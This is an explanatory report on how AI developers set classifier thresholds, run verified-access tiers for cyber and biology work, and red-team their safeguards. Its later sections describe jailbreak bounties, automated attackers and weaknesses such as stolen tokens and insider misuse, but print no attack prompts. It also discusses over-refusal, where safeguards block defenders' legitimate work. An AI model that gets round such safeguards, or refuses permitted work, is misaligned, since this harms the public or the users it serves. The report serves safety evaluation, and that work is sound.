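A classifier produces a score, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking starts. In principle the choice depends on the cost of each kind of error. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the damage from letting a harmful request through, and C the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the better choice when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which works out as

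p > C / (C + H).

If a missed harmful request is 10,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, the developer should block any request with more than about a 0.01% chance of being harmful. Blocking requests near that threshold will be correct even though nearly all of them will be harmless.

Nobody can put a reliable number on H, and classifier scores are not exact probabilities. Developers therefore tend to decide how many wrongful blocks they can accept and catch as much as possible within that limit. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding three limits on the rate of wrongful refusals. On WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points in longer conversations and could not exceed 5% for single questions. On OR-Bench,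 a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, it could rise by at most five percentage points.

Anthropic set the thresholds for Claude Fable 5 with a much larger safety margin than in any earlier launch, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through.

The margin compensates for weak jailbreaks as well as ordinary classifier errors. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, harmful requests score above 70, and an attacker disguises requests in a way that lowers their scores by 20 points. If blocking starts at 70, a harmful request that would have scored 85 now scores 65 and gets through. If blocking starts at 40, the system still stops it. The disguise would still get a request through that would have scored 55, but that request was probably harmless. Anthropic considers the bypass that Amazon researchers reported in June to be this kind of minor jailbreak.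 A jailbreak that lowered every score by 60 points would defeat either threshold.

Anthropic also made wrongful blocks less disruptive for users. When Fable's classifiers stop a request, a weaker model answers it and the user gets a notice. In June the weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic called this fallback "a far better experience than an outright refusal". The fallback reduces C in the formula, which justifies a lower threshold and makes a wide margin easier to justify.

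A developer can shrink the margin by moving the threshold, which lets more harmful requests through, or by building a classifier that better separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Astra's biology safeguards seem to have become stricter. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested the model with its safeguards on. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%.

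### Why most flags are false

When harmful requests are rare, even a very accurate classifier will mostly flag harmless ones. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The service sends each flagged request to a second check, which clears 99% of the false flags and keeps 95% of the true ones.

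| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 99 | about 10,000 |
| Still flagged after the second check | about 94 | about 100 |

Adding a second check after the classifier raises the share of correct flags from one in a hundred to nearly half, but it also lets through five more harmful requests, for a total of six.

The second check also adds little computing, because it handles only about one request in a thousand. If it takes 100 times as much computing per request as the classifier, it adds about 10% to what the classifier uses. Running it on every request would multiply the total by more than 100. For the same reason, Astra's safety reasoner and Anthropic's larger classifier examine only what a layer that uses less computing passes to them.

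The improvement depends on the second check using evidence that the classifier didn't. If the classifier flags a security lecture because it contains the word "exploit", and the second check reacts to the same word, the lecture will stay wrongly flagged.

The same arithmetic applies to real systems. At the 0.05% refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues reported, 10 million requests would produce 5,000 refusals. If only 100 of the requests were harmful, 98% of the refusals would be mistakes even if the system caught all 100, so a single block is weak evidence against a user.

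A flag is more likely to be correct when harmful requests are more common. If one request in a hundred is harmful among accounts already under suspicion, the same classifier would catch 99 harmful requests in 10,000 and wrongly flag about 10, so about nine flags in ten would be correct. This is why OpenAI's stricter treatment of higher-risk accounts makes sense. Innocent people would make up a much smaller share of those hit by a broad block in this group than in the general population, where they would be the majority.

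### The cost to defenders

Security professionals object that wide margins affect them most, because their ordinary work looks like an attack. Bianco, for example, complained about delays during an intrusion. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), frequent interventions have been a major complaint about Anthropic among developers, and one company founder said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly for this reason.

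Averages can hide how unevenly interruptions fall across users. At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That could mean rare interruptions for everyone, or interruptions in every session for one user in twenty. Because the classifiers target cybersecurity and biology, the second is probably closer to the truth for people who work in those fields.

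Both companies accept that they block too much. OpenAI said before Astra's release that the safeguards would create more friction than it ultimately intends. It warned that they might interrupt defensive work, long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Anthropic's main reply is that the alternative was a later release. It says that waiting for more precise biology classifiers would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the same reason for Anthropic's current safeguards, which allow the company to offer the model to all users. It also presents better classifiers as a way to give defenders more access.

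This is a good answer to anyone who would have preferred no release, because a defender whose request goes to Opus 4.8 still gets the help that was available before Fable 5 came out. It is less convincing to someone who wanted a narrower margin. The fallback is least useful for the hardest flaws, where a stronger model would help most, and an attacker may be using another model without these restrictions.

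Later changes suggest that the launch margin was wider than necessary. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in its coding tool, Claude Code. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in November, Fable 5.2 reduced cyber blocks by about another 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Combined, the two cyber reductions would leave about 16% of the original blocks, but Anthropic measured them on different sets of products. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1. Users will notice fewer blocks straight away but can't tell whether more harmful requests now get through, so testing that claim depends on people who attack the system.

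September's reduction came from a policy change as well as better classifiers. Anthropic began to let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, but still redirected penetration testing, exploit generation and searches for flaws in compiled programs to weaker models.

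## Setting access tiers for verified users

Penetration testers and intruders can send identical requests, so a single boundary for all users either blocks the testers or helps the intruders. If a developer receives 10,000 requests to turn a known flaw into a working exploit, 9,900 from defenders and 100 from attackers, a single boundary means either refusing the defenders or helping the attackers.

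Suppose users can prove who they are. The senders of 5,940 defensive requests do so, and so do the senders of two harmful ones, using stolen accounts or false documents. The chance that a request is harmful is then about 0.03% among verified users and 2.4% among everyone else. A developer that considers a missed harmful request 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful block should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful, so it would allow the request from a verified user and block the same words from an unverified one. It would still block 3,960 legitimate requests and answer two harmful ones, but by its own weighting, those errors are together about 40% less bad than blocking everyone.

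These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why developers create access tiers. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) sets out the usual principle that more powerful or permissive capabilities should come with stronger vetting, security and monitoring.

### Which capabilities go in which tier

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 partners, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing widely used software. It did not offer any version of the model to the public. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 more organizations.

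A week later Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. The public got Fable 5, with strict safeguards, and a few Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the same arrangement for the current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. In October Anthropic added Mythos to its Cyber Verification Program, which had offered a single level of access to weaker models. It also divided the programme into three tiers and moved Glasswing members into the highest.

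OpenAI went for larger numbers sooner. In April it was expanding its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported. In August it split access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. At the start of December 2026 the two companies' tiers looked like this:

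| Tier | Intended work | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches | Individuals and organizations |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Penetration testing, exploit development, vulnerability research | Organizations |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Individuals and organizations |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Penetration testing, exploit development | Organizations, up to 75 users each |
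| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organizations, up to 25 users each |

Anthropic and OpenAI both keep exploit development, which Anthropic classes as high-risk dual use, mostly in tiers that individuals can't apply for. For approved users, Anthropic adjusts the safeguards on its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. OpenAI does something similar with its main models, but Red also includes models that OpenAI trained specially for security work, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber.

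Google is harder to place in this comparison because it both received Mythos Preview as a Glasswing partner and sells access to Claude through its cloud service. Its cloud customers in Anthropic's programme must meet Anthropic's conditions.

### What Daybreak Blue changes

OpenAI measured how often its models completed various security tasks with and without Daybreak Blue.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Sol with Blue | GPT-6 Astra | Astra with Blue |
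|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Cyber red teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Blue, both models also completed every task in finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities. But in a separate test, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of what OpenAI calls "arbitrary cyber requests".

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that the test behind that last figure measures how often a model will respond to advanced requests, such as developing chains of exploits or getting around a login. Sol completed 1.5% of these requests without Blue and 2.0% with it. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built from Sol, completed 95%. Sol's low scores therefore mostly reflect refusals, not a lack of skill.

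Blue removes the separate systems that screen Sol's cyber requests but keeps the model's refusal training. Completion of proof-of-concept exploits then rises by 85 percentage points, so the screening systems must have been blocking most of those requests. Completion of advanced requests barely changes, because Sol's refusal training still blocks them. A malicious Blue user would have one less safeguard to defeat. This matters more on Sol than on Astra, because Sol's refusal training is much weaker against jailbreaks.

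OpenAI ran the tests behind the Blue figures to check that its safeguards leave room for defensive work, so the tests include no attackers trying to hide their purpose or get around a refusal. The figures give a fair idea of how useful a stolen verified account would be to an attacker, since the completion rate for proof-of-concept exploits on Astra is nearly 40 times as high with Blue. They don't measure how often misuse happens, how many verified accounts attackers hold, or how soon OpenAI would notice.

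The Astra figures don't apply to most Blue users. Under OpenAI's access rules at the end of November, Astra keeps its standard safeguards for Blue users unless their organization also has approval for Red. GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red itself. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and older models, so individual defenders get looser safeguards only on models that are older or less capable than the best available.

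Red is mainly a more permissive tier, and its special models aren't better at everything. Sol with Blue did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on the standard version of ExploitBench, and GPT-5.6-Cyber also wrote less detailed vulnerability reports.

### Checking identity and purpose

Identity is the easier thing to check. Anthropic asks individuals for a physical passport or similar document, and may ask for a live selfie. It asks organizations for their legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI also verifies identity, and it considers how much an applicant could strengthen other people's security. OpenAI doesn't guarantee approval to applicants who buy a contract.

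A developer can't inspect the agreement behind every penetration test, so it looks for signs that the applicant really does this kind of work. For Red Team Access, Anthropic accepts different evidence from different applicants:

- An in-house team needs proof of a serious security programme, such as a recognized certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year. It also names its leader and supplies evidence of the team's skill, such as a redacted test report.
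- An established testing firm needs one public credential, such as an accreditation or recent credit for discovering a catalogued flaw.
- A smaller firm without such a credential must have been registered for at least a year. It needs public information about its services, two certified testers and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they are authorized to test critical systems, and must list what they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each of these applications with the US government.

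This evidence is about an applicant's past. In-house teams have to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but when a later request arrives, Anthropic mostly has to trust that the approval exists. The checks would also miss a dishonest tester at an otherwise honest firm.

### Securing the account and limiting its use

Accounts with more access are more attractive to steal. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have a physical security key and turns off password sign-in and codes sent by email or text message. It gave existing users until 1 October to comply.

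Anthropic requires more security controls at each higher tier. Defense Access currently requires multi-factor authentication and weekly replacement of API keys, the secret codes that programs use to sign in. From 15 December, it will require authentication that resists phishing and will no longer allow long-lived keys. Red Team Access adds background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Specialized Access adds malware protection and a single company sign-in system. Organizations attest that they have these controls, so protection partly depends on their honesty and competence.

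In most business products, an administrator has to turn on access after approval. An OpenAI administrator enables Daybreak for particular users or projects, and a user of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, then turns it on for a request. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains that an administrator assigns access to chosen workspaces. A thief who steals the account of an employee without access therefore still faces the standard safeguards. Anthropic's Team plans lack this protection because approval covers every user on the plan.

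Each tier still has limits. For all users, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference. A team approved to test a power grid can look for a way in, but it can't ask for help damaging the equipment. OpenAI prohibits breaking into any system without permission, and some safeguards can still block a Red user.

Approval for cyber work doesn't loosen either company's biology safeguards. Both companies run separate programmes for life scientists. OpenAI's is for vetted organizations, with stronger checks on the institution and a review of the intended use. This separation makes sense because a good record in network security isn't evidence that someone should get help growing viruses.

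Developers can also take access away in stages. OpenAI's April plan lists reducing quotas, requiring a new sign-in, moving to a lower tier and removing access completely. Anthropic says it may review, narrow or withdraw access it has granted. An organization that exceeds its seat limit in Anthropic's developer console loses the extra access in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

The stricter cyber mode that OpenAI uses for higher-risk accounts is in effect a tier below the default. A defender whom OpenAI wrongly suspects loses some help but keeps the account, and OpenAI may prompt them to apply for trusted access. OpenAI can therefore apply the stricter mode on weaker evidence than it would need for a ban. An attacker who notices the extra refusals can try to open another account, so the mode works best when new accounts are hard to get. Astra also has a stricter boundary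 for biology, and scored 0.977 out of 1 for safe answers when OpenAI tested it there.

One business account may serve thousands of people. OpenAI lets such businesses attach an identifier to each person's traffic, so that OpenAI can restrict one user without cutting off the rest.

### How gated access fails

Stolen credentials are the obvious danger. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, cites an August 2025 theft in which attackers took the access tokens of an AI chatbot that many companies had connected to Salesforce, the customer database service, and used them to copy large volumes of customer data. The tokens let software connect without a person signing in, so physical security keys on employees' accounts would probably not have helped. Replacing tokens every week limits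 the damage, because one stolen at a random moment would work for three and a half days on average. That could still be long enough for a serious attack, because AISI's median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra took under 16 hours.

Sharing access can be as harmful as having it stolen. If an approved company builds a less restricted model into a product, its customers may get the company's permissions without passing any checks. Both developers therefore limit approved accounts to internal work unless they approve the product or service separately. Anthropic accepts applications for services in which the approved company's staff run the model and customers see only the finished work, but not yet for products that let customers prompt a less restricted model themselves.

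Insiders are harder to stop because they have passed the checks and hold valid credentials. Suppose each approved user has a 0.1% chance per year of misusing their access or losing control of it. The chance of at least one such incident in a year is then about 2.5% for a team of 25, about 7% for a team of 75, and over 99% for a programme with 5,000 users. The seat limits on Anthropic's higher tiers make sense for a single organization, but any programme large enough to help most defenders should expect some of its trusted accounts to be misused or compromised.

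Contractors complicate this further because the approved organization may not control their devices or know when they leave. Anthropic tells companies that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm submit its own application. Anthropic also restricts the two higher tiers to members of the team named in the application.

The worst leaks are those that can't be reversed. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues count this as accidental exposure. Because Meta had given researchers the model itself, it could not have undone the leak by withdrawing their approval. Users of Daybreak and Mythos instead send requests to a model on servers they don't control, so the developer can cut off a stolen account once it notices the theft.

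Misuse is difficult to notice when the developer keeps no record of what customers ask. Some businesses insist on zero data retention, which means the developer doesn't store their prompts or the answers. They may have good reasons, such as medical confidentiality. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that under this arrangement the company's existing safety systems judge each interaction separately, so they can miss someone who spreads an attack over many requests.

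OpenAI's Private Safety Processing keeps the records on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that the customer controls. Automated systems look for patterns across the records and send OpenAI only the type and severity of any problem. OpenAI requires this system for customers who want to use GPT-6 Cyber, its newest specialized model, without data retention. It should catch patterns that the older systems miss, but OpenAI's staff can't read the conversation behind an alert unless the customer shares it. If the person misusing the model also handles the customer's security alerts, they could block the investigation by not sharing the conversation.

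Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default and is developing a similar system for checking records in a customer's own storage. Until that is ready, customers who are already exempt from retention can still use the Cyber Verification Program. Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, doesn't support the human review of safety flags that the programme normally requires, so only exempt customers can use the programme there. On Google's cloud platform, customers must turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location they use.

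### Who is left out

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models is now a source of advantage in security, alongside talent, data and infrastructure. If a large testing firm gets a less restricted model and a new competitor doesn't, the large firm can work faster and win more clients. It also gains references that help it get approval next time. A firm less than a year old fails Anthropic's small-firm test, however good its staff are. Independent researchers can't apply for Anthropic's or OpenAI's exploit-development tier, although they may find the same kinds of flaws as a corporate team.

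Users without approval face refusals as well as a slower model. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

Defenders outside the US depend on the policies of American companies for access, and sometimes on the US government. When assessing an organization, Anthropic considers the laws where it operates, whether somebody could divert the capability and whether a government could compel access. It is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI restricts access in places it considers high-risk and speaks of expanding access with "trusted democratic allies". In June, Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it couldn't verify nationality. It later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations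 first.

One of the companies' replies is that the programmes are already broader than the complaint suggests. Glasswing's June expansion covered more than fifteen countries, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency received access. Individuals can get Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. Its target for Red Team Access is two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews.

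OpenAI agrees with part of the objection. In its April plan, it argues against limiting these models to a few partners, because attackers will use whatever tools they can get. It also notes that many small hospitals, schools and water utilities couldn't run such a model themselves, and proposes to reach them through security vendors and government-supported programmes. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a partner programme that brings its cyber models into security products and managed services.

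Anthropic has taken a similar approach with Mythos 5. In August, it began offering Mythos 5 to partners for use in products that return only patches or alerts. It also set up a $35 million fund of Claude credits for organizations that help secure open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

These are good answers for a water utility that mainly needs to find and fix flaws in its systems. The utility may even be safer with a vendor's product than with an exploit-writing model that its staff don't know how to supervise. But these answers do little for an independent penetration tester, who has to direct the model, or for a capable security firm in a country that the companies consider risky. More paperwork may not help that firm, because the companies object to what its government could demand from it.

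### Access for outside evaluators

People who test a model for its developer may need a different kind of access. A defender wants the model to do security work, while an evaluator may also want to know why it refused or what happened inside it. Hurel and colleagues used three workshops with a total of 39 experts to develop a matrix for deciding how much to reveal. The project, which Google supported, covers private evaluators and independent researchers but not government regulators.

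An evaluator can have one of three levels of access to a model. Black-box access lets the evaluator send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds partial information about the model's workings and may let the evaluator train it further. White-box access includes everything, even the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

The matrix then sets types of access against types of risk. A rating is high if the access is a primary means of causing the harm, medium if it makes the harm meaningfully easier and low if it contributes only indirectly. For an evaluator who can send requests and see the model's outputs, the ratings are:

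| Risk | Rating |
|---|---|
| Bypassing the safeguards | High |
| Copying the model by collecting its answers | Medium |
| Using the model to cause real harm | Medium |
| Theft of the evaluator's credentials | Medium |
| Access that continues after the work ends | Medium |
| Working out how the developer built the model | Low |
| Accidental disclosure | Low |

Giving an evaluator even the most limited access carries a high risk of a bypass, since finding bypasses may be the evaluator's job. Refusing access would remove that risk but also prevent the test. A developer could instead give the evaluator a separate account that expires on a fixed date, and require secure storage for any prompts that get past the safeguards. An evaluator who only needs to see which safeguard blocked a request doesn't need the model's weights, and withholding them removes the most direct way to steal the model.

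The ratings come from research, public incidents and expert judgement, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. They describe how much a type of access contributes to a harm, not how likely the harm is. A developer would also have to estimate how secure the evaluator is, because the same prompts and test results are much safer with a team that protects them well.

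## Testing safeguards by attacking them

Nobody can tell from a classifier's design how long a determined person would need to get past it, so developers pay people to attack it and build programs that attack it automatically. In 2026, reported results ranged from success within six hours to no universal jailbreak after 1,700 hours. The safeguards, testers, tools and definitions of success all differed, and a result means little without those details.

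### Setting up the test

A useful test starts with a claim that could turn out to be false. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers first state what their safeguards have to prevent and which attackers they have to stop, and then collect evidence. For example, a developer might claim that a criminal group with ten accounts and a month to try can't get a working exploit for a water company's pump controllers. This is specific enough to test, whereas "our safeguards are robust" is too vague. The organizer can also see from it that the test requires paying for a month's work by people who know how to break into networks.

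According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the company expects its classifiers to hold up for several days of continuous attack by top experts, though it doesn't expect them to be perfect. A weekend of attacks by amateurs couldn't test whether the classifiers are that robust.

Most of the practical choices then push the result in one direction or the other.

| Choice | Makes safeguards look stronger | Makes safeguards look weaker |
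|---|---|---|
| Testers | Newcomers | Specialists who have attacked the developer's earlier models |
| Pay | A prize that few expect to win | An hourly wage |
| Access | A chat window, with no way to undo a blocked step | Automated access, with a report of which layer blocked each attempt |
| Knowledge | What any user can see | The internal policy and the monitor's reasoning |
| Enforcement | Bans, as for ordinary users | No bans, whatever the testers do |
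| Success | A complete, working attack | Any prohibited answer |

Real attackers can keep attacking for longer than any test lasts, so developers often give testers advantages that attackers lack. OpenAI let its internal testers read GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and the policies behind its safeguards. For a test of its biology safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI prototypes, the monitoring models' reasoning, and versions of the model with some guardrails removed. It also switched off some safeguard layers and some enforcement so that AISI could attack the remaining parts separately.

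With this much access, a tester may find in days a weakness that would take an outsider months to find, so the tester's time is no longer an estimate of the outsider's. A developer that wants to find and fix weaknesses should give testers as much access as it safely can. If it wants to know how long a criminal group would need, it should also run a test with ordinary accounts.

Testers also need to attack the version that users will get. Much of the outside testing for Fable 5 used Claude Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards. In the public part of the testing, both models had the same classifier, but Anthropic had to train a separate activation probe for each, so the two systems may fail on different requests. Even small changes can matter. Trajectory Labs, a red-teaming company, had a method that worked on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch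 version.

### Deciding what counts as success

Anthropic distinguishes between task-specific jailbreaks, which get the model to complete one cyber task, and universal jailbreaks, which unblock most or all of them. Testers need a varied set of tasks to tell the two apart. Anthropic's set included exploiting vulnerabilities, writing ransomware and compromising a target system.

The test used tasks that two older models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, could usually complete. So when a tester could not get Fable 5 to complete one, the safeguards were a more likely reason than a lack of ability. But a jailbreak that works on these tasks might not work on the harder tasks that make Fable 5 more dangerous than its predecessors.

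A jailbreak can also get an answer but lower its quality. It can confuse the model or leave it so little room to work that its code doesn't run, and either problem reduces the attacker's uplift. Under Anthropic's draft method for rating jailbreaks, uplift is also smaller if only some of the outputs work and an expert has to pick those out.

OpenAI checks in stages whether a jailbreak makes the model less capable. It first assesses whether the jailbreak gets the model to do more of what the policy prohibits. If so, testers run the jailbroken model on a small part of ExploitBench, which tests exploit writing, and then on the full set to see how much ability it has lost.

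ExploitBench is well suited to this kind of testing because it gives partial credit and programs grade the attempts. According to Anthropic, it covers 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. It tracks 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to running any command the attacker chooses. The grading programs repeat the attack with the computer's memory arranged differently, so a model can't pass by reusing a memory address that worked once.

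With safeguards off, Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, reached 78% of the milestones for writing browser exploits, and Opus 4.8 reached 40%. If a jailbreak of Fable 5 reduced its score to 40%, the attacker would have defeated Anthropic's strongest safeguards to get a model about as good at this work as Opus 4.8, which is much easier to jailbreak. If the jailbroken model still scored 75%, the attacker would have nearly all of its ability to write these exploits.

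However, a jailbreak that helped only with ransomware or pump controllers could score zero on ExploitBench and still be dangerous. Astra may also have memorized some of the older flaws during training, so it could score well under a jailbreak that would leave it much less useful against unfamiliar software.

Someone also has to decide whether each attempt succeeded. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that Trajectory Labs submitted 11 candidate breaks in September. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic concluded that one was permitted work and six had produced no working exploit. The other four had produced working exploits, but only with a second, weaker model supplying critical parts. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as well on their own. Evaluators could therefore count eleven breaks, four or none, depending on whether they require a working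 exploit and whether they exclude results that weaker models could roughly match.

Public claims of a jailbreak lead to the same argument over what counts as one. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Developers have an interest in a narrower definition than hackers do. Agreeing on the definition before testing starts, and letting a third party judge disputed cases, would avoid much of this disagreement.

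### Old attacks, adaptive attackers and automated search

The test that takes the least effort is replaying a fixed set of known attacks. It is easy to repeat, so it is good for comparing versions and checking that old fixes still work. Before Astra's release, OpenAI found no material regressions on the past jailbreaks it reran. Neither previously reported cyber jailbreaks nor systematic variations on known attacks produced qualifying exploits on ExploitBench.

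A persistent attacker will stop using methods that no longer work, however, and two tests of Fable 5 show how much a fixed set of attacks can miss. An outside partner that Anthropic doesn't name sent the model harmful cyber requests that each needed a single answer, both without a jailbreak and with 30 public ones. Fable 5 complied with none of them. AISI attacked the same launch safeguards and developed a new jailbreak for single-answer requests within a few hours.

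Adaptive attackers behave more like persistent people because they read each answer and change their approach. OpenAI scores its models against such attackers for each attempt budget (the number of attacks allowed) and counts a single unsafe answer as a failure. Astra did better than earlier models against attackers quite different from those OpenAI had used in training. OpenAI ran this test without the production classifiers, so the results measure only the model's own resistance.

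Scores at each budget can distinguish models that have the same average. Suppose two models each fail against 1% of attacks, with the attacks spread evenly over 100 harmful goals. The first model's failures are random, so an attacker who makes 100 attempts at any one goal has a 63% chance of success. The second model always fails on one goal and never on the other 99, so repeated attempts at those 99 are useless and the developer knows exactly what to repair.

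Anthropic's automated attacker is a version of Opus 4.7 without safety training. It tries to get another model to complete a short cyber task, and it has up to 400 turns and can go back after a block. In June it succeeded on 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. Anthropic doesn't consider the 5% a serious weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and dual-use.

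That may be right, but it depends on what happens with more attempts. If every run had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten runs at each task would complete about 40% of the tasks. If the attacker always succeeds on the same few easy tasks, ten runs would still give about 5%. Results for several different numbers of attempts would help to distinguish these cases.

In September, Anthropic removed two tasks, added seven, improved the grading and ran the attacker eight times on each model. It also retested Fable 5, because the June figure was no longer comparable, and found that Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

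Automated attackers can also search for new methods. OpenAI estimates that one part of its search against Astra used the equivalent of 200,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's A100 chip, or almost 23 years on a single chip. This estimate covers only the computing for Astra, not for the models attacking it. The search found more jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI then added mitigations.

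GPU-hours are a poor measure of how hard a test was, because a better attacker can find more weaknesses with the same amount of computing. An outsider repeating the search would also have to send the attempts through OpenAI's service without seeing Astra's reasoning, and would risk losing accounts.

Automated studies can test many goals without testing any of them persistently. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* made hundreds of thousands of attempts with four families of automated attack, but spread them over 7,826 harmful goals and two models, an average of at most about 64 attempts per goal on each model. Such a study is useful for finding weak topics, but it provides little evidence about what someone could achieve by working on one goal for a month. An automated attacker is also limited to the strategies it can generate, and it learns to satisfy the program that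 scores its attempts, which may not be the same as causing harm.

### Specialists, government testers and bounties

Human specialists can invent approaches that no program has tried. For Astra, OpenAI hired four private red-teaming organizations that had all worked on its earlier models. They used a special interface that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required the jailbreak to get more prohibited help from the model while leaving it able to do the work.

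OpenAI's internal search found new jailbreaks, which is consistent with the outside firms' failure. The internal testers had more information and a great deal of computing power, and OpenAI says only that their jailbreaks elicited help with exploits, not that they would have met the criteria it applied to the firms. OpenAI doesn't say how many hours the firms spent, so it is hard to know how reassuring their failure should be.

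Anthropic reports that its outside testers mostly attacked Opus 4.8 protected by Fable-like safeguards. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware and failed. ALICE found inconsistent blocking of borderline requests but couldn't get the model to complete any of the tasks. Trajectory Labs got the model to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. It also found jailbreaks for several simpler tasks, but they didn't work on other tasks.

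Anthropic reports that 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts on Fable 5.1 without getting anything an attacker could use as a weapon. An automated attacker from Gray Swan, another red-teaming company, got useful information for 2 of 100 dual-use queries and for none of 100 harmful ones.

Firms like these usually work for a fixed number of hours on tasks the developer has chosen, and they want the developer to hire them again. Familiarity with the system saves time, but it may also lead them to repeat ideas they have already tried.

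Government testers depend less on the developer's money, and AISI's results have been among the least flattering to developers. But they have limited time to test. AISI had a short window before Fable 5's launch and had to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks, in which the model takes many steps and uses software tools. It warned that the time it needed did not measure how Fable 5 compared with other models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June repair. Anthropic says CAISI agrees that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong", but the announcement doesn't include testing hours, methods or success rates.

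Bounties pay for results, so they can attract many people with different ideas. Gray Swan and Anthropic ran two for Fable 5. The public one used Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. By 5 June it had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimated took roughly 1,000 hours of work. Participants found two task-specific jailbreaks, both on simpler tasks, and no universal one. The private one used Fable 5 itself and received 2,000 submissions, none successful.

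The participants worked under restrictions that a real attacker could avoid. They couldn't automate their attacks through Anthropic's API or rewind a conversation after being blocked. Anthropic's automated attacker could rewind, which may be one reason it completed some tasks with Fable 5 while the private participants completed none.

Prizes also work less well as safeguards improve. Suppose a prize is $20,000 and a skilled person expects to need 1,000 hours to win it. The expected pay is $20 an hour, and it falls to $2 if the safeguards take ten times as long to beat. The best people will then do something else, and a long list of failed attempts may mostly come from people who had little chance. Anthropic had a similar problem with its private bounty, which was so difficult that the company switched to paying testers by the hour, partly to keep them engaged.

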